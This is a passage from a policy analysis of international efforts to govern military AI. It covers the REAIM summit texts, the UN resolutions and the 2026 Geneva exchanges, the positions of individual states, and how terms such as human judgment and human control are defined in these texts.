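Its five core recommendations go further than the principles. Two call for states to apply law and ethics in detail and adopt policies that guarantee human responsibility, both at home and in their own forces. The other three would require new international arrangements: an agreement on nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a central network of experts.

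### Pathways to Action (A Coruña, 2026)

The third summit took place on 4 and 5 February 2026, later than planned. Spain wanted it to turn agreed principles into "effective and tangible measures", according to *Summit 2026*, by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The resulting text has seven introductory paragraphs and 21 recommendations, and it had the fewest endorsers of the three summit texts. *A Coruña Declaration*, the ministry's list of endorsers, names 45 states and does not include the United States or China.

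Most of the new provisions concern administration inside defence ministries and armed forces. Under paragraph 13, personnel should go through "a structured training and familiarisation phase" before they use a system in operations. Much like measures H and I of the Declaration, paragraph 15 calls for testing requirements in procurement rules and for a system's defined uses to match what testers have validated. Paragraph 18 calls for audit trails and ways to report incidents. Paragraph 21 encourages each state to appoint a national focal point, such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer", to coordinate this work across government and with other countries.

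If a ministry adopted all this, investigators of a mistaken strike would have records of how the targeting program was built, tested and used, and would know which official was responsible for policy on it. The 2026 text does not entitle anyone outside the state to see those records.

The Blueprint had encouraged confidence-building between states without giving much detail. Paragraph 23 of Pathways to Action suggests that governments, "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate", share their policies and methods of legal review, hold joint exercises, explore visits to one another's facilities and consider arrangements for communicating in a crisis. The visits would also have to be feasible and consistent with national security, so they would fall far short of inspections.

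Paragraphs 10, 12, 19 and 20 cover human responsibility. Paragraph 10 makes states and individuals accountable for omissions as well as actions, which could cover a commander who fails to train staff or an officer who fails to check a recommendation. Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", which addresses the officer's situation more directly than anything in the earlier texts. How much human involvement is appropriate depends on circumstances such as the function performed and the person's training and fatigue. Paragraphs 19 and 20 cover measures that would show who decided what, such as rules of engagement, interface design, clear chains of command and reviews after an operation.

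Pathways to Action drops the earlier paragraph on nuclear weapons and has no equivalent of the Blueprint's phrase about human "control over the use of force". It explicitly builds on the two earlier texts, so states that endorsed the Blueprint have not gone back on it. But a state that endorses only the 2026 text has not accepted the Blueprint's wording on control.

Pathways to Action is also the first REAIM text to mention artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them. Paragraph 11 warns that rapid advances may outpace the methods for checking that systems are secure and reliable. The summit's first plenary session covered the subject, according to REAIM's programme (2026), but Pathways to Action contains no separate safeguards for such systems.

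The last four recommendations concern cooperation with industry and researchers. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that develop military AI, with Microsoft and Hitachi America among the collaborators. Like the summit texts, the guidelines are not binding, but they could matter more than another paragraph addressed to states because companies make many of the decisions about data, testing and design.

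*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Dawn, 2026) reports that Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uneasy about endorsing more concrete policies. The new text still left them considerable freedom. It uses its firmest verbs for familiar practices, such as to "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" documentation, and weaker verbs for several of the newer ideas, such as to "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" the appointment of a focal point. As in Seoul, the whole list follows the words "we invite".

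### What the third summit took from the commission

*The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, compares Pathways to Action with the commission's report. It finds that the summit generally incorporated the report's three guiding principles but only two of its five core recommendations.

| Core recommendation | In Pathways to Action? | RSIS's explanation for the omission |
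|---|---|---|
| Base military AI on ethical principles and international law | Yes, paragraphs 8 to 10 | |
| Agree "at a legally binding level" to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control | No | Nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals |
| Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility, based on training and testing | Yes, paragraphs 12, 15 and 19 to 21 | |
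| Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society | No | States are wary of the cost of new forums |
| Create a centralised network of experts | No | States are wary of the cost of new forums |

Even the two accepted recommendations appear in the summit text in weaker form. The commission wanted legal and ethical principles translated in enough detail to identify unlawful uses of AI, but paragraphs 8 to 10 identify none. It also wanted policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, whereas the summit text mostly encourages and recommends procedures. The participants "take note" of the commission's report, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without adopting its contents.

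Two outside researchers inferred the explanations in the table. Their account of the nuclear omission is plausible but incomplete. The United States endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, which included a nuclear paragraph, so a general dislike of conditions does not explain why even non-binding language disappeared in 2026. The commission's proposal was also milder than its heading suggests, since it would have accepted national declarations instead of an international agreement.

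Cost better explains the other two omissions. Paragraph 24 of Pathways to Action supports regional centres of excellence, "knowledge-sharing hubs" and directories of contacts. These would provide some of what the commission wanted from an expert network without requiring states to fund a central body.

The permanent dialogue may be taking shape at the UN instead. The commission had suggested that a yearly REAIM meeting could grow into a dialogue hosted by an existing secretariat or within the UN system. In October 2026 the First Committee approved a third resolution on military AI from the Netherlands and South Korea, which provides for a "structured dialogue" (Nguyen, 2026, *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*). The more states discuss military AI at the UN, the more REAIM will need a purpose of its own. Robin Geiss, UNIDIR's director, told the A Coruña summit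 that REAIM was "at an inflection point".

### The fourth summit

The A Coruña summit ended without a host for the next one, and RSIS doubted whether there would be another. On 19 June 2026, Kenya's technology envoy, Philip Thigo, announced at a UNIDIR conference in Geneva that Nairobi would host the fourth summit, the first in Africa, in April 2027. TechArena (2026) initially gave the dates as 7 and 8 April, but a 25 October defence ministry release, *Kenya Champions Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Shape Global Security*, gives them as 14 and 15 April.

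Kenya is a natural choice for an initiative that critics consider too narrow. It endorsed Pathways to Action and has hosted regional consultations. In October it held a preparatory event at the UN in New York with South Korea and the Netherlands, which suggests that the two founding countries are still involved.

Thigo said Kenya's 2027 summit would concentrate on "practical implementation", including training, the readiness of institutions and cooperation with industry (Etyang, 2026, *Kenya to host global military AI summit in 2027*). The Kenyan announcements do not mention a fourth outcome text. Not producing one would fit the advice of RSIS, whose researchers thought the series might need to move beyond such documents and work on concrete ways to apply safeguards.

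The Nairobi summit is about implementation, but none of the three texts requires governments to report what they have implemented. Delegates will have to rely largely on what governments choose to tell them.

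## The UN talks on military AI beyond autonomous weapons

Every UN member can take part in the General Assembly's discussions of military AI, including states that REAIM hosts do not invite. The Netherlands and South Korea, which started the summits, have sponsored a resolution on the subject each year since 2024. These resolutions organise discussion more than they set standards. States used the first to request a report and the second to call a three-day meeting in Geneva, and the third provides for a "structured dialogue".

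### Why rules on autonomous weapons may not reach decision support

Much military AI beyond autonomous weapons is routine. In a July 2025 report, UNIDIR mentions software that manages supply chains, predicts when equipment will need maintenance and creates realistic training scenarios. It also suggests that AI could help forces comply with humanitarian law by incorporating proportionality assessments. That use is more sensitive, because people are legally responsible for judging proportionality.

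Decision-support systems are the main reason for discussing military AI separately from autonomous weapons. If states banned every weapon that selects and engages targets without human action, an officer could still take a list of buildings recommended by software and approve each strike within seconds, because a person would still be giving the order. An air force that wanted to keep an autonomous weapon might also add a person to approve each target, then argue that the weapon was no longer autonomous.

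If the program has mistaken a clinic for a command post and the officer has no time to check, it may make little difference to the people inside that an officer, and not a machine, made the decision to fire. But an officer with enough time, information and authority to refuse can catch mistakes that an autonomous weapon would act on. The conditions in which the officer decides therefore matter, and a definition of autonomous weapons does not settle them.

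### The first resolution, December 2024

UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 refers to AI in weapons as well as in systems that support military operations, so it does not exclude autonomous weapons altogether. But states asked for a report focused on areas other than autonomous weapons, evidently to avoid duplicating the CCW talks, whose "ongoing and valuable work" they acknowledged.

The resolution divides the life of an AI system into eleven stages, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. Two of them are sale and procurement, which the Political Declaration hardly addresses. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies but set no other conditions for selling or buying a system.

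The resolution mentions human judgment only in the preamble, which gives background, and not in the numbered paragraphs, which contain the recommendations. In the preamble, states recognise the need for safeguards, "including measures that relate to human judgment and control over the use of force". The wording is almost the same as in the Blueprint from the Seoul summit three months earlier.

In the numbered paragraphs, the Assembly called on states to share knowledge voluntarily with developing countries. Its firmest instructions went to the secretary-general, who had to collect states' views and catalogue "existing and emerging normative proposals", meaning ideas for rules or standards. The Assembly also sought views from companies, scientists, campaigners and the International Committee of the Red Cross.

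### The secretary-general's report, June 2025

Secretary-General António Guterres published the report (A/80/78) in June 2025. Bruun and colleagues count 49 submissions, 31 of them from member states. In 2024, 73 states had replied to a similar request for views on autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them, which is plausible after a decade of talks in Geneva. But 165 states had voted in the First Committee to request the new report, and at least 134 of them submitted no views of their own. The report is therefore a weak guide to what most governments want, though it is a useful record of arguments.

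States expected military AI to bring greater speed, better precision and fewer errors than people make. They feared that it would leave less time for targeting decisions, weaken human control over the use of force, widen the technological gap between countries and cause conflicts to escalate by accident. In the report, speed is both a benefit and a danger. A program that lists buildings in minutes saves an officer days of work, but the officer may then be expected to decide in minutes too.

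Many states wanted rules to depend on how armed forces use AI rather than on the technology itself. An image-recognition model could then be subject to strict rules in a targeting program and light ones in a warehouse. States also proposed clear operational boundaries, measures against bias and malfunctions, and systems whose workings people can understand and trace. Most of these proposals resemble measures in the Political Declaration.

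The report lists 11 priorities for further dialogue. Only two, autonomy in the use of force and AI that directly supports combat operations, concern particular military functions. The others are broader and include compliance with international law, shared definitions, data governance, confidence-building between states, and national regulation that would also cover private companies.

In his own conclusions, Guterres expressed concern about the use of AI in fighting in densely populated areas and about uncertainty over how international law applies to AI. That uncertainty is awkward for governments that consider existing law sufficient. He recommended that states take "concrete steps" towards "a dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI.

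### The second resolution and the Geneva exchanges

The First Committee approved the second draft on 6 November 2025, according to the Arms Control Association. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 80/58 on 1 December, by 167 votes to 5 by the UN's count. The document is dated 5 December, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, gave as the adoption date when it invited states to the exchanges.

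The invitation concerned the resolution's main decision, which was to hold informal exchanges about Guterres's report. Guterres had recommended something more ambitious. According to UNODA, the mandate was for states to "further share perspectives", so participants could not adopt rules or recommendations. Companies, academics and campaigners had the right to participate fully. Bruun and colleagues think states may have chosen Geneva over New York to draw on the expertise built there during the autonomous weapons talks.

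The exchanges took place from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), divided them into 13 sessions. One of the earliest began with the question "What is the 'military domain'?", which suggests that participants could not assume they agreed on even basic terms. Three sessions covered the eleven stages of an AI system's life, and the last day covered proposals and next steps.

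The session on deployment and use was the most relevant to the officer. It covered decision-support systems and the use of force, particularly decisions that people must make quickly. UNODA asked delegates what supervision, override mechanisms or "decision-validation processes" are necessary, especially when AI contributes to decisions with strategic implications. For the officer, validation might mean that a colleague has to confirm the target from a separate source, a check that the Declaration's measure on training does not require.

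The resolution required UNODA to give the First Committee a written factual summary of the exchanges. No published version is known, so the best accounts come from outside observers. In *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, Klare (2026) reports that experts described programs that recommend courses of action to commanders, as well as the Maven Smart System, which US forces used to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. Many participants warned that faster decisions leave less time for informed human judgment and increase the risk of civilian casualties and unintended escalation. The United States did not attend, so its diplomats could not answer questions about Maven.

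### Options raised in June 2026

Klare reports proposals ranging from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems, to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions involved in killing people, to exchanges of information. Participants did not reach consensus on any of these, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures. Participants largely agreed that further consultations would be useful.

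A binding ban is the only one of these options that would legally bar the officer from using the program, but it would also be the hardest to define. Targeting begins long before a strike, with collecting and sorting intelligence, so a broad ban might cover software that only picks out the useful minutes of drone footage. It could also prohibit a program that warns the officer about a hospital next to the target. A narrow ban, limited to software that recommends what to attack, would avoid these problems but be easier to evade. An army could call its program an intelligence database and let officers infer the obvious targets from it.

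The voluntary pledge is similarly hard to define, since it is unclear when AI is "involved" in a decision to kill. It would also not be legally binding. But a government that made the pledge would have to explain publicly why it used a targeting program, which could make the pledge more demanding than most of the REAIM texts.

Exchanging information would not change the officer's situation, at least at first. Governments could compare how they test systems and train staff, and a ministry might adopt a safeguard that had worked elsewhere. This is probably the easiest option to agree on, but it would mainly help governments that already want to be careful.

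States agreed more about where to continue the talks. Vestner and Cleobury report that most wanted a new UN process open to every country. Many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member can join and which can draft recommendations, as the obvious choice. Several states wanted to give it a narrow task, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, because a group covering all of military AI might achieve little.

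Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission instead. All UN members belong to it, but it decides by consensus, so any government could block a recommendation. The commission was also an impractical choice in 2026. Earlier that year, the United States had opposed an agenda item on emerging technologies there, and the commission could meet only informally, to discuss its working methods.

A working group would face the same choice between majority voting and consensus. Vestner and Cleobury suggest that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since each could block an outcome it disliked. But under that rule, states that want firm limits on AI in targeting would need the agreement of the governments least likely to accept them. Majority voting could give those states a stronger text, but the leading military powers might ignore it.

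### The structured dialogue, October 2026

South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed in Geneva that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly should do next. On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved the third resolution, with 171 states in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI.

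The dialogue's format, dates and decision-making rules remain unclear. The name suggests something more regular than the three days in Geneva but less ambitious than the working group many states had wanted. Whether it matters will depend largely on whether its participants can write recommendations and have a set end date. Without these, the dialogue could become a series of annual statements.

Timing may explain the cautious choice. Vestner and Cleobury had noted that many states wanted to know the future of the autonomous weapons talks before they committed to a new process on military AI. But the First Committee met in October, before the CCW's review conference on 16 to 20 November. A dialogue let the sponsors continue discussing military AI without asking states for that commitment. The conference then agreed to keep talking but made no firm commitment to restrict the weapons, as AP's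 *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The military AI dialogue will therefore probably run alongside the weapons talks for some time.

The full Assembly still has to vote on the text. On 4 December, Beijing time, it adopted a Chinese resolution on international cooperation in peaceful uses of technology, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua, but as of 5 December no result is known for the military AI text. The Assembly adopted the two earlier resolutions by large majorities, so it is unlikely to reject this one.

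### UNIDIR's centre and forum

On 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, UNIDIR launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which combines research, training and dialogue. Vestner and Cleobury see it as a stable source of expertise in Geneva that would be useful before and after any new process begins, but not as a substitute for talks between governments.

According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, said the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. American support is a little surprising because the United States stayed away from the exchanges in June. But rival powers probably find it easier to fund a research centre, since it cannot vote on rules for anyone's armed forces.

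The centre was due to launch a forum on 22 October for governments, companies and others who work on military AI. The news report called it the first international forum for the key players, which overlooks the three REAIM summits. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, but said more about two related projects. One is a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies, and the other concerns armed groups, which Geiss said already use AI to plan and carry out operations and organise supplies.

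The work with companies may turn out to be the most practical of these. Suppose a company supplies similar targeting software to several air forces. If it makes the software show more clearly when a recommendation is uncertain, officers in all of those forces could benefit, whatever their governments have agreed at the UN. But the guidelines are voluntary, and a customer might prefer a rival's program that doesn't show this uncertainty and produces targets faster.

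### Whether many forums help or hinder

By late 2026, governments could discuss military AI in several places with different members and rules:

| Forum | Who takes part | How states decide | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All UN members | Majority vote | First Committee has approved a structured dialogue |
| Disarmament Commission | All UN members | Consensus | Met only informally in 2026 |
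| CCW | 128 parties; others can attend | Consensus | Talks on autonomous weapons to continue |
| REAIM | Invited states, companies, researchers and campaigners | Each state chooses whether to endorse | Next summit in Nairobi, April 2027 |
| Political Declaration | Endorsing states | Each state chooses whether to endorse | United States has suspended its efforts, according to Vestner and Cleobury |

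The Security Council has also held formal meetings on AI, in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Vestner and Cleobury worry that having so many separate discussions on military AI scatters effort and slows progress. Diplomats already have to follow UN working groups on cyber security, outer space and biological weapons, and states of all sizes struggle to take part fully. Guterres's report also records the view that initiatives outside the UN, though useful, could undermine more inclusive work. A government with few disarmament experts may have to choose between talks in Geneva, talks in New York and a summit, while a large government can send delegations to all of them and favour whichever suits it.

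The sponsors of the Assembly resolutions would probably reply that the forums complement one another, since the summits include companies and researchers and the UN includes every state. Some evidence supports this. The Seoul Blueprint's language on human judgment appeared in the first resolution within three months. Bruun and colleagues recount that South Korea used a Security Council debate in September 2025 to launch the REAIM commission's report. In Geneva, UNODA asked how the autonomous weapons talks could inform policy on other military AI.

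But these examples mostly concern ideas and wording, which are easy to share when the same two governments sponsor the summits and the resolutions. The forums can improve one another's texts, but work in one can also give governments a reason to postpone decisions in another. Bruun and colleagues found that the CCW experts' three-year mandate had made states cautious in other forums, and Vestner and Cleobury describe the same hesitation over a new process on military AI.

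Merging the talks into a single forum would save smaller governments time and money, but it would not make the leading military powers more willing to accept limits. If the merged forum worked by consensus, one of those powers could block its decisions on every military use of AI, including uses that states can now discuss elsewhere. Horowitz and Kahn are more concerned about speed, because armed forces are already adopting AI while many of the talks proceed at a "glacial pace". They also note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations to A Coruña than to Seoul.

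## Which states support these texts, which refuse, and why

The UN resolutions on military AI win large majorities, but only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit had endorsed its text when the meeting closed. China has voted for the UN resolutions but has endorsed no military AI text from outside the UN since the 2023 Call to Action. The United States wrote one of those outside texts and now opposes the UN process. Russia rejects both the UN process and the outside texts.

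### Eleven states and six texts

In the table, "yes" means a state endorsed the text or voted for the resolution in the General Assembly. A question mark means the state's position is unconfirmed.

| State | Political Declaration | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 | UN vote, 2024 | UN vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| China | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
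| Russia | No | No (not invited) | No | No | No | No |
| India | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel | ? | No | No | No | ? | No |
| Ukraine | Yes | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Turkey | Yes | ? | ? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pakistan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
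| **Total in favour** | over 50 (2024) | about 60 | about 60 | 45 | 159 | 167 |

The A Coruña column follows the list Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published after the summit. For the 2025 vote, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names only the opponents and abstainers. Sixteen UN members did not vote, so some "yes" entries in the 2025 vote column are safe assumptions rather than recorded facts.

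The table has no column for the 2026 resolution because there is no known list of the states that opposed it or abstained in the First Committee, and no known record of their explanations. On 30 October, 171 states voted in favour, so at most 22 of the UN's 193 members opposed it, abstained or did not vote. It is uncertain whether the United States voted no again, though nothing suggests that it changed its position.

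### Why the published totals differ

Governments can endorse a summit text or the Declaration at any time, so the number of endorsers depends on when they are counted. The A Coruña text had 35 endorsers when the summit closed on 5 February 2026, 40 by late February and 45 on the ministry's later list. The Declaration's list also grew in November 2023. Each figure was correct when counted, but comparing the 35 from A Coruña with a later count for another text exaggerates the decline in endorsements.

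UN vote totals vary between committee and plenary. The first resolution had 165 votes in the First Committee but 159 in plenary, with 2 against and 5 abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The drop probably reflects lower attendance more than lost support, since the Assembly voted on Christmas Eve.

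The committee vote of 6 November 2025 was almost certainly 163 to 5, with 5 abstentions. The chair announced those figures, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record of the debate. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the committee closely, gives the same figures in *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). The Arms Control Association reported 166 votes to 5, which may include states that missed the vote and reported their intentions afterwards. The UN publishes such intentions alongside the results in its *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

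In the plenary on 1 December 2025, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

### The United States

Under President Biden, the United States launched the Declaration, endorsed the Hague and Seoul summit texts, and voted for the first UN resolution. Under President Trump, it voted against the second resolution in November and December 2025, did not endorse the A Coruña text in February 2026, and missed the Geneva exchanges that June.

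The change came more from Washington than from the resolution. The draft that the Dutch delegate introduced in 2025 had only one major addition, a proposal for three days of informal exchanges. The American delegation objected to where these might lead. In its explanation of vote, a short statement of a delegation's reasons, the United States promised to "reject any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It feared a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology and over American "warfighters", and called any attempt to settle the future of AI at the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty".

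This is hard to defend as a description of the resolution, because the Geneva exchanges could not adopt even a recommendation. It is more reasonable as a prediction, since the sponsors were openly proposing a step-by-step process. The Dutch delegate said that they did "not presume a fixed endpoint", which was meant to reassure hesitant governments but would hardly reassure one that wanted no process at all. A year later, the sponsors proposed a further step, the structured dialogue.

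According to UN Transcripts, the American delegate also denied that human rights law is relevant to military AI. The written explanation does not include that passage.

The Arms Control Association connects the vote with Trump's aim of winning a "race" for global dominance in AI, and with the technology industry's complaints about international controls. These factors probably explain more than the official reasons do. The US delegation said it welcomed discussions with other countries outside the UN, which is what REAIM provides, but three months later the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text either. Its objection to UN control cannot explain that decision, or its silence about its own Declaration.

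### Russia

Russia has been the most consistent opponent. It voted against the UN resolutions in 2024 and 2025, and in Geneva its representative opposed any binding measures. It still sent the secretary-general a detailed submission for the 2025 report and, unlike the United States, took part in the exchanges.

Russia objected mainly to the word "responsible". In the committee debate, its delegate argued that the draft used the idea of responsible use to promote an exclusively Western approach. The draft described such use as human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, and the delegate called these criteria controversial and unknown to humanitarian law. Russia also objected to the draft's favourable references to REAIM, to the participation of companies and campaigners, and to any mention of human rights law. It thought the sponsors exaggerated the dangers of military AI, which it believed could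 make weapons more effective and reduce errors.

The criticism that the approach is Western applies more to the summits than to the UN resolutions. Of the 45 states on the A Coruña list, 24 belong to NATO, while only four are African and three are Latin American. But 167 states voted for the 2025 resolution, and one of its two main sponsors is Asian. Russia is right that "responsible" has no settled legal meaning, and some of the resolution's supporters made the same complaint.

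Russia's argument about money is weaker. Its delegate said that the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same discussion at no extra cost, but the UN secretariat's estimates for the Geneva exchanges, read out before the vote, add up to $77,600. A better reason for Russia to prefer the commission is that the commission decides by consensus. Belarus, which abstained, also wanted to keep the subject in the commission and the CCW, which decides by consensus too.

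The delegate also predicted that the exchanges would turn out like the May 2025 New York consultations on autonomous weapons, where, by Russia's account, a limited number of states repeated familiar positions. This was a fair warning about a meeting that could not make decisions, but Russia's own opposition to binding measures also made a substantial result less likely.

### China

China endorsed the Call to Action at the first summit but has never endorsed the Political Declaration. Some websites list it as an endorser of the Declaration, probably because the United States launched the Declaration at the same summit. China attended the second summit, in Seoul, but did not endorse the Blueprint. Some press reports blur this difference between the two summits.

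China has voted for the UN resolutions but did not speak on the draft in the 2025 debate, so its reasons have to be inferred from its conduct and earlier statements. At the first summit it recommended working through the UN, and its later record is consistent with that. A UN process gives China a vote and a say in the agenda, whereas American allies have hosted all three summits so far.

China may also have objected to something the Blueprint added to the Call to Action. The nuclear paragraph cannot fully explain China's position, because the A Coruña text dropped it and China still did not endorse.

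The UN resolutions China voted on mainly asked for a report and a meeting, so its votes do not show that it supports strict limits. A government can vote for both and still oppose rules proposed later. China's position will be easier to judge if the structured dialogue produces a draft that would restrict particular uses.

### India and Israel

India voted for the 2025 resolution as a whole but abstained on two paragraphs, one in the preamble and one on the law that applies to military AI. India (2025) explained that humanitarian law governs armed conflict and that it "does not accept obligations arising out of international human rights law in armed conflicts". It added that human rights law was not the First Committee's business.

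It is disputed whether human rights law continues to apply in wartime. The International Court of Justice has held that it does, alongside humanitarian law. The dispute matters for military AI because humanitarian law has many rules on attacks and very few on privacy. An army that uses software to search a whole city's phone records for suspected fighters would face more legal questions if human rights law applied.

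India, Russia and the United States all object to the resolution's mention of human rights law, though they agree on little else about the resolution. Iran went further and argued that it was premature to say that even humanitarian law fully applies to AI. These objections remain a minority position. The committee kept the paragraph on applicable law by 144 votes to 1, but the 12 abstentions were the most on any of the 14 paragraphs it voted on separately.

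The same objection might explain why India did not endorse the Blueprint, which mentions human rights law, but it wouldn't explain why India refused the Call to Action, which doesn't mention that law. India may also not want to restrict its options while China and Pakistan develop similar technology, but that is a guess, and Pakistan has endorsed all three summit texts.

Israel has said less about its position. Israel, Iran, Russia and the United States were the four states that asked for recorded votes on the 2025 resolution or parts of it, and Israel then voted against the resolution as a whole. Reaching Critical Will lists seven delegations that explained their positions. Israel is not among them, although its delegates spoke about other resolutions the same morning. Israel already has targeting software such as Gospel, so it has an obvious interest in how other states define responsible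 use, but there is no record of whether that interest determined its vote.

### Supporters who wanted a different text

Two of the seven explanations came from governments that voted yes but were dissatisfied. Mexico's delegate said technological change should serve human development rather than make "the military machinery more efficient". Mexico abstained on some paragraphs, objecting that the sponsors used the phrase "responsible use" before UN members had agreed on its meaning. It suspected that countries that already had military AI were setting standards for those without it. It also criticised the resistance to clear language on human control.

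Egypt is in the core group of countries that works with the sponsors, and it voted for every paragraph. But its delegate said that texts should not mention human control in a "thinned out manner" where human lives are at stake, and that the benefits of military AI should not be given the same weight as the risks.

Mexico and Russia both object to the word "responsible", but for nearly opposite reasons. Russia fears that "responsible use" will become a standard for judging its armed forces, while Mexico fears that the phrase will make military AI respectable. The majority of 167 includes states that want firm limits and others that want little more than a discussion, so it would probably shrink if the sponsors proposed a rule.

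### Why a state may back the UN but not a summit text

Governments that voted for the 2025 resolution committed to little beyond a meeting that they could choose not to attend. Governments that endorse the A Coruña text publicly accept a list of practices for their own armed forces, such as testing requirements, audit trails and training before a system is used. Neither text is legally binding, but a journalist or an opposition politician can use the A Coruña text to criticise a defence minister who doesn't follow it.

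The procedures also differ. At the UN, a state can ask for a separate vote on a paragraph, abstain on it, explain why and still support the rest, as India did. REAIM summits offer states a finished text to endorse as a whole. A government with one serious objection can therefore support a UN resolution more easily than a summit text. The gap between 167 votes and 45 endorsements probably comes partly from this difference and partly from attendance, since only 85 states went to A Coruña.

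Support also depends on who wrote the text, because governments that did not help to draft a summit document, or that distrust its hosts, may prefer a forum where every country has a seat. Mexico objected to the resolution's praise for exchanges that Mexico regarded as talks among small groups of like-minded countries. A state can reject all of these texts and still cooperate in other ways. Russia, for example, helps to fund UNIDIR's centre, according to ABC News.

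Most governments that support only some of these texts choose the UN resolutions over the summit texts, because the UN is more inclusive and its resolutions are less demanding. American policy since 2025 has gone against this pattern. The Trump administration seems to object mainly to the UN's claim to speak for everyone.

### Numbers and military weight

None of the four summit and UN texts since September 2024 has had the support of both the United States and Russia, and only the first UN resolution had the support of both the United States and China. The United States, China, Russia and India are all missing from the A Coruña list. The Stockholm institute estimates that those four countries accounted for more than half of the world's military spending in 2024.

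The remaining endorsers still include significant military powers. Britain, France and Pakistan have nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea have large defence budgets and advanced industries, Turkey exports armed drones, and Ukraine is using AI in a major war. The A Coruña practices would affect a good deal of the military AI now in use, and many of the companies that sell it, if all these states applied them.

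Ukraine endorsed the text even though armed forces under attack have the strongest reasons to avoid anything that might slow them down. It may have concluded that the text would not constrain it, or it may have wanted to stay close to the European governments that supply it with weapons. Finland, which has a long border with Russia, also endorsed the text, but Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the list, so fear of Russia does not predict a government's choice.

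Great-power support for the summit texts has fallen as the texts have become more specific. The United States and China both endorsed the Call to Action, the United States but not China endorsed the Blueprint, and neither has endorsed Pathways to Action. The change of president explains the American shift better than the wording does. The United States endorsed the Blueprint and wrote the Declaration, both fairly detailed, and then voted against a UN resolution that contained almost no demands. The growing detail is a more plausible reason for China's refusals, since it has had the same leader throughout.

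## What human judgment means in these texts

Governments disagree about the role of people in military AI partly because they use different words for it. Egypt wanted stronger language on human control in the 2025 UN resolution, while American diplomats reject the term "human control" in the autonomous weapons talks. Under some of the competing phrases, a person only has to be accountable for an attack, while under others that person must also have had a real chance to assess it.

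Human judgment is a person's informed assessment before or during a use of force, and human control is the ability to direct, limit or stop a system. An officer can have one without the other, for example by studying a building carefully and then launching a missile that nobody can call back, or by holding an off switch for a drone without knowing what it is about to hit. Most states in the autonomous weapons talks want a text that mentions both, because each serves a separate purpose in complying with the law, as Bruun and colleagues explain.

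### Six phrases

"Human responsibility" has the widest support, probably because it restricts armed forces the least. Similar language appears in the CCW experts' 2019 principles and in all three REAIM texts. The phrase requires someone to answer for the result but doesn't limit what the machine may do. A weapon could choose its own targets as long as a commander accepted the blame. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. The argument has merit, because a court would struggle to convict a commander for an attack that the commander could neither foresee nor stop.

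The preamble of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* calls for armed forces to use AI within "a responsible human chain of command and control". This goes a little further than responsibility, because people with authority must order the operation, supervise it and answer for their subordinates. But it doesn't require a person to be involved in any particular decision. If a general approves a targeting program and a colonel reads weekly reports on it, the chain of command may be intact even though nobody looks at the individual targets.

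The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. Under the directive, weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise such judgment, but they may still select and engage targets without anyone approving each strike. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside researchers, explains that American officials deliberately avoid setting a single threshold. In their view, a defensive system under attack from drones may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) used over a city.

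In March 2026 the American delegation proposed "good faith human judgement and care" as an alternative to "human control". Good faith depends more on honesty than on the quality of information, so a reviewing officer who sincerely trusted a faulty program could meet that part of the standard. The officer might still fail the "care" part, but only if states agreed on how much care it requires.

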